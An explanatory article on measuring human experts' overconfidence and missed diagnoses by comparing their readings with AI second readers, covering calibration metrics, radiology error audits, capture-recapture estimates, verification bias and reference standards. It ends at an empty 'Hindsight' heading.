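# Can AI expose and measure overconfidence in human experts?

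## What is overconfidence in an expert, and how is it measured?

Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgments than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly with quiz questions, and medical researchers have looked for it in doctors, who must often decide on incomplete evidence. AI programs now examine many of the same X-rays, tissue slides and case notes as human experts. When a program and an expert disagree, a hospital can record the disagreement, and someone can later work out who was right. These records may reveal mistakes that nobody had counted. It is harder to tell from them whether the experts were overconfident, because an expert can be wrong without having been too certain.

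### Error, confidence and override

A radiologist who reports a chest X-ray as clear when it shows a tumour has made an error. She may have been overconfident if she was nearly certain that the X-ray was clear, but not if she thought it was a close call and wrote "clear" because the report needed an answer.

Suppose an AI program then marks a suspicious spot, and the radiologist looks again and keeps her reading. An expert's decision to keep a judgment against the AI's advice is called an override. Overrides are an unreliable sign of overconfidence, because the program may raise so many false alarms that ignoring it is sensible. A radiologist with real doubts may also override the program because she is in a hurry.

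There is also evidence that confidence can change when a decision does not. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents read mammograms, then reassessed them with an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, more often raising it than lowering it. So in many cases, they kept their classification and became more confident in it. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking again.

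### Kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, like a student who believes he got five of ten quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, like a student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. To test for overprecision, researchers ask for an estimate of a number, such as the length of the Nile, and for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the true value. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) reports that such ranges contain the true value as little as half the time.

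These can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores while wrongly believing that they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. Suppose someone expects to score about five out of ten on a quiz, but finds it hard and vaguely feels that they scored two. That feeling could be wrong, so a sensible guess lies between the two numbers, perhaps three. If the true score is two, that guess is an overestimate. After an easy quiz, the same reasoning produces an underestimate.

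So we should expect even a reasonable person with imperfect information to appear somewhat overconfident on difficult cases. This is a problem for research on experts, which often uses such cases. It would be just as much of a problem for a file of disagreements between humans and AI, if the disagreements cluster on difficult cases.

Most medical studies ask doctors how sure they are of a particular diagnosis. Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision are the same for a single answer, because a doctor who is too sure that she got the case right is overrating both her performance and her knowledge. These studies also leave out overplacement, since they do not ask doctors to compare themselves with colleagues.

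### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the judgments an expert makes with 80% confidence should be right. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example: if a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% for a group of patients, 30% of them should have it. A well-calibrated expert still makes confident mistakes, because one in ten of the judgments she makes with 90% confidence should be wrong.

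The simplest measure is the over-under index, which *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* defines as mean confidence minus mean accuracy. It runs from −1 (complete underconfidence) to +1 (complete overconfidence). The Brier score works case by case instead. For each judgment, take the stated probability *p* of being right, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* judgments, and lower is better:

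Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Imagine three radiologists who each read ten scans and get seven right.

| Radiologist | Stated confidence | Over-under index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every scan | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% on every scan | +0.25 | 0.27 |
| C | 90% on the seven she got right, 40% on the three she got wrong | +0.05 | 0.06 |

For B, each correct reading adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total is 2.725, or about 0.27 per scan.

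All three have the same error rate, and B is clearly overconfident. A is perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence never varies, so it can't be used to tell which scans need another look. C is slightly overconfident on average, but she is less confident on the scans she gets wrong. Psychologists call the ability to do this resolution, or metacognitive sensitivity. The Brier score depends on both resolution and calibration, so a poor score does not by itself prove overconfidence.

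Researchers who want to measure only calibration often use the expected calibration error. They group judgments by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. The expected calibration error and the Brier score can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test on blistering diseases of the mouth, the AI model Claude had a better Brier score than Gemini (0.047 against 0.056), while Gemini had a much better calibration error (0.083 against 0.251).

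### What studies of doctors have found

In *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, Meyer, Payne, Meeks and colleagues (2013) recruited 118 general internists from an online community of American physicians. Each doctor diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. For each case, they received the patient's history, then the physical examination, then general test results and finally the definitive test. After each of these four steps, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

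The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their mean confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. The more confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests. On the harder cases, the doctors asked for more reference material but, as Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval* notes, not for more second opinions or referrals.

A 0–10 confidence rating is not a probability, so 6.4 out of 10 can't strictly be read as "64% sure" and compared with 5.8%. A doctor who picks 6 may mean that she is about as confident as usual, and the scale doesn't specify how often she should be right. She may also be rating something other than her confidence in the diagnosis. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low*, an interview study with 20 physicians, separates confidence in the diagnosis from confidence in what to do next, and a doctor can easily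 have one without the other.

The comparison between easier and harder cases still holds despite this objection, because the same doctors used the same scale for both. The size of the gap is less certain, because it is based on two hard cases, which nearly everyone got wrong, and because no real patient was at risk.

Asking for explicit probabilities removes one problem, but the question must also measure overconfidence. The survey *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis before and after Testing* (2021) found that practitioners overestimated the chance of disease before testing in every scenario. Overestimating the chance of a disease is different from being overconfident. A doctor who gives a 30% chance to a disease with a true chance of 5% is badly wrong, but is hardly too sure that the patient has it.

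In an earlier experiment with milder results, Charles Friedman of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues gave nine difficult cases each to 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. The cases often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis. The researchers measured confidence indirectly, by asking how likely each person would be to seek further help. Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005) reports that faculty got 50% of cases right and residents 44%, but that confidence matched correctness at nearly the same rate in both groups, in 64% of cases for faculty and 63% for residents.

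When doctors' confidence did not match their correctness, they were more often underconfident than overconfident (about 64% versus 35% of mismatches among faculty). Faculty were confident in roughly a quarter of their wrong diagnoses and doubted nearly half of their correct ones. Some of that doubt may have been ordinary caution, since a careful doctor might look up a case she believes she has solved.

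The students had the highest match, 78%, because the cases were too hard for them and they knew it. But medical students were the most overconfident group in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, which compared answers with biopsy-supported diagnoses. They were less accurate than residents and board-certified dermatologists, and their confidence was also lower, but not by enough to match their accuracy.

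A more recent experiment used many more cases per doctor and a confidence scale closer to a probability. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, asked 52 French physicians to sort 60 written headache cases into urgent and non-urgent. The scale ran from "I make my decision randomly", which counted as 50%, to complete certainty. The doctors were right 78.6% of the time, but their confidence averaged 87.5%. Forty-six were overconfident and six were underconfident.

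That gap of about nine points is small compared with the one Meyer and colleagues' figures suggest. The doctors' confidence was a weak guide to their accuracy, as it was typically only four points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. They were no less confident on cases with a single warning sign, though these were much harder than the rest. When asked at the end what share of the cases they had got right, the doctors tended to guess too low, so they looked overconfident on individual cases but underconfident about their overall performance.

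Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (2025), reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration. Confidence rarely matched accuracy, but some studies found overconfidence and others found underconfidence, notably among trainees. Experience did not reliably improve calibration, although experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising and adjusting to complex cases.

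The more consistent finding is that confidence varies too little with difficulty. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* shows the same pattern in another profession. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 70% across cases, while mean confidence stayed between about 6 and 7 out of 10.

One weakness of this literature is its distance from practice. Of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, 57% used written cases, and only four came from radiology and four from pathology. One study found that nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Researchers who followed real patients often had no established right answer for comparison, so they could measure confidence but not calibration.

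### What routine records leave out

Hospitals can often find out eventually whether a diagnosis was right, but they rarely know how sure the doctor was. In *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021) reviewed 850 admission forms from one month at the Royal London Hospital. Of the 420 forms that gave a single diagnosis, 309 (74%) contained no expression of certainty or uncertainty.

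That figure includes 83 entries that named only a symptom or a laboratory result, such as chest pain, which would not normally need a qualifier like "probably". Even if none of the 83 had a qualifier, about two thirds of the remaining diagnoses also lacked one. A doctor who wrote only "pneumonia" could have been certain or guessing.

Radiology reports are a partial exception, because radiologists routinely write "likely" or "possibly". Wang and colleagues paired 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital with reports of matching CT scans, which show more detail, and treated the CT reports as the truth. They took the range of probabilities that each phrase conveys from a survey of radiologists.

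Radiologists were overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". They also tended to be overconfident about infection and underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The method assumes that each radiologist means the same thing by "likely" as those surveyed, and it covers only patients who had both kinds of scan. Still, researchers can use it to measure calibration from routine records if the wording indicates how confident the expert was.

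A second reader is a person or program that examines a case independently of the first expert, before or after the first report is final. An AI second reader can raise a disagreement flag, an alert that its reading differs from the expert's. A hospital can also run the AI in shadow mode, storing its output without showing it to the expert, so that it doesn't influence the expert's reading. An audit log is a time-stamped record of what the AI showed and what the expert then did.

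A hospital can use these AI tools to find likely errors and count overrides, but it can't measure an expert's overconfidence unless someone also asked her how sure she was.

Collecting confidence only for the flagged errors would not fix this. Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure of each of 100 readings and gets 90 right. She is perfectly calibrated, but a file of only her ten mistakes would show her as 90% sure and wrong every time. The file also needs her 90 correct readings, including those the AI agreed with and did not flag.

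Chen and colleagues suggested adding a box to the admission form, beneath the working diagnosis, where doctors would rate their certainty from 1 to 10. They conceded that one doctor's 90% would not mean the same as another's, and that doctors might answer differently if they knew researchers were watching. If an AI also reads the case, the doctor would have to fill in the box before seeing its output, because a later rating would partly reflect whether the AI had agreed with her.

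## How does an AI second reader uncover errors that nobody had counted?

A missed finding usually leaves no trace in a hospital's records. If a radiologist overlooks a small bleed in the brain, she reports the scan as normal, and her report looks like a correct one. The hospital learns of the mistake only if something else reveals it, such as a later scan or a complaint. Colleagues could find more of these mistakes by reading every scan again, but that takes about as much work as the first reading. With an AI second reader, they need to reread only the scans where the program and the report disagree.

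In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (2021), Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues used an AI program to recheck 4,946 emergency head CT scans from a trauma centre in Berlin and 17 hospitals in its network. They wanted to know how many cases of bleeding inside the skull the program would find that the original reports had missed.

### From a finished report to a count of misses

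Experts have to record their judgment before the AI can influence it. In Berlin, radiologists had reported on all the scans between May and September 2020, before the hospitals began using the AI. The researchers then ran the AI, made by the company Aidoc, on the stored images. It flagged each scan with a suspected bleed and coloured the suspicious area. It also rejected 46 scans for poor image quality, and the researchers left these out. Poor images are hard for people to read too, so the radiologists may have made errors on those scans that the study could not count.

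To compare the Berlin reports with the AI's output, an independent radiologist classed each report as positive or negative for bleeding. This discards any hedging, since a report of a "possible" bleed has to be counted as one or the other.

For larger collections, a language program can extract the findings from the reports instead. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) checked 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals this way. One program examined the images, another turned the reports into standard labels such as "nodule", and the software flagged any X-ray where the first program had found something that the labels lacked. It flagged 21.1% of the X-rays, but a radiologist judged that only 0.9% of the flagged X-rays contained clinically relevant misses. Vague wording in the reports caused some of the false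 flags. A radiologist who writes "known extensive disease" may have seen every nodule without listing them, but the software would treat them as missed.

If radiologists mark abnormalities on the image, software can compare their findings with an AI's by position instead of wording. RADAR, presented in *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025), flags any region that the AI considers abnormal and that overlaps none of the radiologist's marks. Its developers found no public collection of real oversights to test it on, so they deleted some of the radiologists' marks, and RADAR flagged 78% of those regions. Real misses may be harder to catch, since a radiologist had already seen every abnormality whose mark was deleted.

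Disagreements then go to adjudication, in which a person or panel decides which reading was right. The Berlin reports and the AI disagreed on 162 scans. One of two neuroradiologists, who specialise in images of the brain, examined each of these without knowing what the report or the AI had concluded. Adjudicators can be wrong too, but taking their verdicts as correct gives this table:

| | AI flagged a bleed | AI flagged nothing |
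|---|---|---|
| Report described a bleed | 205 (nobody rechecked these) | 33 real bleeds, 10 false alarms |
| Report described no bleed | 29 real bleeds, 88 false alarms | 4,579 (nobody rechecked these) |

The neuroradiologists could not settle the remaining two scans.

The AI thus found 29 bleeds that the radiologists had missed. It also missed 33 bleeds that they had reported and raised 88 false alarms to their 10, so it was not the better reader. A second reader that is less accurate than the first is still useful if it makes different mistakes.

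The study found 267 bleeds in all (205 + 33 + 29), and the radiologists missed 29 of them. Their miss rate, the share of true cases they did not report, was therefore 29/267, or 10.9%. As a share of all 4,946 scans, the 29 misses are only 0.59%, because most of the patients had no bleed to miss. Kundisch and colleagues also describe the 29 as a 12.2% increase in detection, because they compare them with the 238 bleeds that the radiologists had reported.

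The outcomes of the 29 patients help explain why nobody had counted these errors. An MRI had revealed one bleed while the patient was still in hospital. Six patients were scanned again after further falls, and those scans showed their bleeds being reabsorbed. Two had died of unrelated causes. Doctors who reviewed the cases thought 16 of the patients would normally have spent one to three days under observation. By the time of the review, more than seven months had passed, and the doctors invited only one patient back for a scan. A hospital that looked for errors only among complaints and deaths would probably have found very few of the 29.

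### Before, during or after the expert's reading

This count was possible because the radiologists had worked without the AI. Other arrangements preserve less of the expert's own judgment:

| When the expert sees the AI's output | Is her unaided judgment on record? |
|---|---|
| Before she reads the scan, as an alert | No |
| While she reads, beside the image | No |
| After a first reading, but before the report is final | Only if the system saves the first reading |
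| After the report is final | Yes |
| Never (shadow mode) | Yes |

Aidoc's program normally sends alerts to the radiologist's workstation so that she can read urgent scans sooner. If radiologists in Berlin had received these alerts, the count of errors would have been too low. A radiologist who would have overlooked a bleed might have reported it because of an alert. The patient would have benefited, but the report would have agreed with the AI, and the record would have looked the same as if she had found the bleed herself.

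Topff and colleagues favour running the AI after the report is final, partly because it doesn't interrupt the radiologist's work. The patient may still benefit if someone reviews the AI's flags quickly. Shadow mode gives researchers a record equally free of the AI's influence, but nobody acts on a missed bleed until someone opens the stored results. Saving a first reading and then showing the AI's output avoids this delay, but the expert has to record two judgments on every case.

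### Bleeds that both missed

The 10.9% figure is correct only if none of the 4,579 scans that both the radiologists and the AI considered clear contained a bleed. Kundisch and colleagues call the likelihood of an error in these scans "vanishingly small", and they may well be right about any single scan. But even one error per thousand of them would add nearly five misses to the radiologists' 29, in a study that found only 267 bleeds.

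Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If a third are, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake. The method also works for two overlapping lists of patients. *Estimating undiagnosed dementia in England using capture recapture techniques*, for example, applies it to diagnoses in primary care and hospital records.

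In Berlin, the two lists are the bleeds that the radiologists found and the bleeds that the AI found. The radiologists had reported 205 of the AI's 234 bleeds, or 87.6%. If they were equally good at finding the bleeds that the AI missed, the 33 that they found there are also 87.6% of the total. That total would be about 38, which leaves about 5 that nobody found. Hammond, van der Heijden and Smith (2023), in *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures*, give the general formula, which here becomes:

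Bleeds that both missed = (radiologists only × AI only) / both = (33 × 29) / 205 ≈ 4.7

The radiologists would then have missed 33.7 of 271.7 bleeds, which raises their miss rate to 12.4%.

One of the formula's assumptions is that neither list contains false cases. This is uncertain because nobody rechecked the 205 scans on which both the radiologists and the AI reported a bleed. The assumption most likely to fail is independence, meaning that the radiologists are equally likely to find a bleed whether or not the AI found it.

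Some bleeds are hard for both radiologists and AI to see. Of the 29 bleeds that the radiologists missed, 20 were smaller than 5 mm, as were 16 of the 33 that the AI missed. Image artifacts, such as streaks caused by dense bone or metal, affected more than 40% of each group of misses, but only 10.9% of the scans on which the report and the AI agreed. But the AI often missed bleeds directly under the top of the skull, while the radiologists more often missed those beside the membrane between the two halves of the brain.

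If the same bleeds tend to escape both readers, the formula gives too low a number. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that such dependence between lists is common in public health. Hammond and colleagues give an example with a population of 1,000 people, where one list covers 70% of them and another covers 80%. The odds ratio between the lists is 2, so the odds of being on one list are twice as high for people who are on the other. About 85 people are on neither list, but the formula gives only 42. The estimate of the whole population is off by just 4%, which might be good enough for a census. But counting the errors that both readers missed depends on the number on neither list, which the formula underestimates by half.

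The true number of cases that both readers missed is the formula's answer multiplied by the odds ratio. With an odds ratio of about 3.2, the radiologists and the AI in Berlin would have missed 15 bleeds in common, and the radiologists' miss rate would be 44/282, or 15.6%.

A study from Stockholm suggests that dependence this strong is realistic. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) collected readings of 3,902 head CTs from two radiologists and three AI programs, then rechecked every scan that any of the five had flagged. This revealed some of the bleeds that a given radiologist and program had both missed.

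Their totals imply that the first radiologist, usually a resident, and Aidoc's program found 142 bleeds in common. The radiologist alone found another 10, and the program alone found another 17. The formula predicts that both would miss about one bleed (10 × 17 / 142 = 1.2), but they missed at least seven. Seven shared misses give an odds ratio of nearly 6, which in Berlin would mean about 27 shared misses and a miss rate of 19%. Seven scans are too few to justify applying that ratio to another hospital. The true number of shared misses may also be higher, because nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that all five readers considered clear.

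Apart from the chance variation in any small count, 12.4% would overstate the radiologists' miss rate only if they were especially good at finding the bleeds that the AI missed, so it is best treated as a lower bound. A third reader would let statisticians estimate the dependence between each pair of readers, but they would still have to assume that this dependence was the same whether or not the third reader found the bleed.

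### Checking the scans on which both agreed

Verification bias occurs when the chance that a case is checked depends on how the readers judged it. In Berlin, the neuroradiologists checked all 162 disagreements and none of the 4,784 agreements. Any bleed that both readers missed therefore counts as a correct negative for both, which makes both look more accurate than they are.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns against this in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests. It knows of no valid way to estimate a test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, by settling only the disagreements, even if the method for settling them is perfect. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that experts typically advise against the practice. According to the FDA, settled disagreements can show which reader is right more often, but not by how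 much. The Berlin radiologists were right in 121 of the settled disagreements and the AI in 39, so the radiologists were more accurate overall on these scans. Kundisch and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their design and describe their miss rates as estimates.

Checking only some of the disagreements can add another bias. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes a review of 11 X-rays on which an AI had flagged rib fractures that the reports did not mention. The researchers chose these 11 partly because the patients had also had a chest CT, which could show whether the fractures were real. But doctors tend to order CTs for patients they are more worried about, so real fractures may be more common in these 11 cases than in the other disagreements. The researchers called the review exploratory.

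The FDA advises checking at least a subset of the agreements as well. The subset should be random. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* that a random sample makes the estimate valid even if the other source of cases is very unrepresentative. To estimate how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had had a recurrence, they combined hospitals' reports with a review of the medical records of 200 randomly selected patients. Each new case found in the sample also represents cases among patients outside it.

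If the Berlin researchers had asked a neuroradiologist to examine 300 of the 4,579 agreed negatives, and she had found one missed bleed, they would have estimated about 15 missed bleeds in the whole group (4,579/300). That would have put the miss rate at 15.6%.

The result then depends heavily on a single scan. If there really were 15 missed bleeds among the 4,579 scans, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them more than a third of the time. Even if 1% of the agreed negatives were wrong, or about 46 missed bleeds, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). By the usual 95% standard, a sample of 300 with no errors therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. With those 46 included, the radiologists would have missed 75 of 313 bleeds, or 24%. To rule out even 15 shared misses, the neuroradiologist would need to examine about 900 scans without finding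 an error.

Some screening programmes already recheck negatives routinely. Babar, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program*, describe a company that reports about 85% of England's lung screening scans. It takes a random 5% of negative reports, balanced across sites and radiologists, and assigns each to a second radiologist. A panel reviews any report that the second radiologist criticises. The company handles more than 40,000 scans a month, so 5% soon adds up to a large sample. In Berlin, 5% of the agreed negatives would have been only about 230 scans. The second radiologist sees the original report, so she might overlook the same things.

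### Error rates for departments and individuals

Finding out which radiologists in a department miss the most bleeds takes far more data than measuring the department's overall miss rate. Even for all the Berlin radiologists together, the miss rate of 29 in 267 bleeds has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

If 20 equally skilled radiologists had shared those scans equally, each would have had about 13 bleeds to find. By chance alone, about one in five would have missed none, and about one in six would have missed three or more, a miss rate of at least 23%. To measure each radiologist's miss rate as precisely as the group's, the hospital would need about 267 bleeds, or roughly 5,000 scans, per radiologist.

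The same problem affects comparisons between small groups. Kundisch and colleagues report miss rates of 10.0% for neuroradiologists, 11.4% for other consultants and 9.8% for residents. These similar rates don't establish that seniority made no difference, because the neuroradiologists' figure comes from four misses among about 40 bleeds, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

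Rarer conditions take longer still. Babar and colleagues estimate that 1% to 1.5% of lung screening scans show cancer. A radiologist who reads 500 of these scans a year would see only five to eight cancers, so it would take years to learn whether she was missing too many. The company instead monitors how often each radiologist refers patients for further review. Referrals accumulate faster, but a radiologist with an average referral rate may still be referring the wrong patients.

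*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* uses a larger dataset to compare eight radiologists who read mammograms in pairs. The lowest-scoring radiologist found 106 of 171 cancers, or 62%, in nearly 24,000 examinations, and even then the margin of error was about seven points either way. The highest-scoring one found 77%, and the two ranges did not overlap, so the difference between them was probably real. Smaller differences are harder to establish. According to *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, 10 confirmed misses in 10,000 readings are compatible with a true rate of 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand, and 20 misses with a rate of 1.2 to 3.1. These ranges overlap, so a radiologist with twice as many misses as a colleague may be no worse.

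Even with more scans, radiologists would still be working under different conditions. In Berlin, 25 of the 29 misses happened at night, at weekends or otherwise outside regular hours. Those hours make up about 73% of the week, and Kundisch and colleagues note that most emergency head CTs take place on call, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that tired radiologists make more mistakes. To compare the shifts fairly, the hospital would need to know how many bleeds there were on each. Otherwise, a radiologist who often works nights could look worse than a colleague because she sees more patients with bleeds.

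## When the AI and the expert disagree, how is it settled who was wrong?

A disagreement alone does not show who was wrong. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI program's findings with radiologists' reports on 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The two differed on 546 scans (84%), about whether the lungs contained nodules or about their number, size, type or position. A senior radiologist then reviewed these scans and agreed with the original report on all but two.

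If that reviewer was right, the AI made hundreds of mistakes and the radiologists almost none. But the reviewer could see which opinion came from a colleague and which from the software, and may have trusted the colleague more. The radiologists had also seen the AI's output before writing their reports, so they may have corrected some of their own mistakes. The Berlin study avoided both problems, and its method might have given a different count for the same 650 scans.

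### Five ways to settle a disagreement

Researchers score readings against a reference standard, which they treat as the truth. Often no single test is reliable enough to serve as one. According to *Use of expert panels to define the reference standard in diagnostic research* (2013), researchers may then combine several tests by a fixed rule, use a statistical model to estimate who has the disease, or ask a panel of experts to decide.

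The table lists five ways to settle a disagreement between an AI and an expert, roughly from the most to the least trustworthy.

| What settles it | Main strength | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Physical proof or a laboratory test, such as a biopsy | Adds evidence beyond the disputed reading | Doctors mostly test patients they already suspect of having the disease |
| Later outcome | Does not depend on a reviewer's opinion of the case | The disease may have developed after the reading |
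| A second expert who examines the same patient | Can notice what the first expert did not write down | Experts disagree with one another |
| A panel that knows neither reading | Cannot favour the AI or the expert | The panel sees only what is in the record |
| One reviewer who knows what the AI said | Quick and cheap | The reviewer may defer to the AI, or to a colleague |

This order is not strict. A biopsy can miss a tumour if the needle samples the wrong spot, and three specialists who study a scan may judge it better than one tired doctor at the bedside.

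Physical proof is usually available for only a few disagreements. Later outcomes cover more cases, but they can depend on the expert's decision. For example, a judge never learns whether a defendant she kept in jail would have reoffended if released. This problem is called selective labels. In medicine, it can also be unclear whether a disease was already visible when the expert looked.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at five English hospital trusts that analysed 93,326 chest X-rays. The AI and the report disagreed on 28,261 of them, and local specialists reviewed 26,505 of these. The specialists saw nothing that needed action on 21,511 X-rays (81%), but doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers in this group.

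Those 57 cancers can't all be counted as mistakes. Cancer followed about 0.3% of the X-rays in the group, compared with 0.6% of all X-rays in the trial, so the reviewers did identify patients at lower risk. Some tumours may have been too small to see. The AI may also have flagged something unrelated, such as an enlarged heart, in a patient who happened to have cancer.

But other tumours may have been visible. In 53 of the trial's cancer patients, the AI flagged an abnormality on an X-ray that the human reader reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the human readers, but had not yet analysed these cases in detail.

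The paper's abstract also overstates the number of X-rays on which reviewers found something that needed action. It gives 6,750, but reviewers found 4,994, and the other 1,756 were disagreements that nobody reviewed.

### Three kinds of judge in Nigeria

Researchers rarely apply several reference standards to the same patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did so at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and the answers differed by standard. The study covered 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who train for three years and often stand in for doctors in understaffed public clinics.

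Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a note with the symptoms, a provisional diagnosis and a plan for tests and treatment. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, commented on the note, and the health worker then revised it. A physician then examined the patient independently and treated them. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them. After the results came back, the physician rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

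The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their test orders for 33%. After 95% of consultations, they said the AI had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw little or no improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that omitted a medication the patient needed fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%. But the diagnoses were no better, and the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

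The AI suggested nearly four changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones the physician would have agreed with.

Academic physicians from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano were more favourable. They read the notes for 59 of the patients but never met them. Like the on-site physicians, they did not know which plan had been revised.

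| Who judged the plans | Patients | Original plans with an error | Change after AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 450 | 64% | −1 point (may be chance) |
| On-site physicians | 59 | 93% | −4 points (may be chance) |
| Academic reviewers | The same 59 | 63% | −16 points |

The first row leaves out patients from the early weeks, when a software fault meant that physicians always saw the original plan first. The 59 patients are also not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases where the physician had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. This selection helps explain the 93%. But the academic reviewers found errors in far fewer of the same plans. The physicians and reviewers agreed on whether a plan could cause short-term harm barely more often than they would have by chance.

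The laboratory tests showed little benefit from the AI. After its feedback, the health workers ordered 42 more tests for anaemia and urinary tract infection, and only two were positive. They also dropped about 30 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more accurate.

The tests also showed that the physicians were an imperfect standard. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the physicians had ordered a test for only four, as had the health workers before seeing the AI's feedback. Of 15 patients with malaria, the health workers would have tested 13 and the physicians nine, although the health workers would also have tested many more patients without it. If Abaluck and colleagues had relied only on the physicians' plans, most of the decisions not to test patients with anaemia would have looked correct.

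The academic reviewers seem to have preferred the revised plans largely because of patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI's feedback apparently led health workers to do more about it, although the researchers had told the AI to give it low priority. The study cannot show whether the reviewers or the on-site physicians were right. The reviewers may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have concluded, after talking to the patients, that more aggressive treatment would not work or was not what the patients had come for.

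Anyone who judges care from notes also depends on what the health worker wrote down. A bad plan may look sound if she leaves out chest pain that the patient mentioned. She may also have considered a risk without recording it, which can make a good plan look careless. AI feedback that prompts her to write a fuller note can therefore reduce the number of apparent errors without improving the patient's care. All 18 health workers who answered a question about their record-taking said the AI had improved it.

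Error counts taken from notes therefore partly measure documentation, which is also a reason to be cautious about a Kenyan study of a similar tool. Incomplete notes can mislead the AI too, but in Kano they explained only a small part of its weak advice. When the researchers gave it the physicians' record of the symptoms instead, its advice on tests moved closer to the physicians' plans, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from theirs.

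### When the experts' answer key is wrong

In physics, experts can often settle a disagreement by checking the calculation. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists who had already solved them, and gave the problems to several AI systems. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially appeared to get several problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the physicists, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in each case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

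If the researchers had trusted the answer key, they would have recorded the experts' mistakes as the AI's. A hospital can make the same error if it tests an AI against radiologists' reports and counts every difference as a false alarm. Nobody recorded how sure the physicists had been, so their mistakes are not evidence of overconfidence.

The expert and the AI are less likely to both miss an error here than in Berlin, because most of the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. An expert and an AI that make different mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so their answers were not always independent of AI.

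### Hindsight

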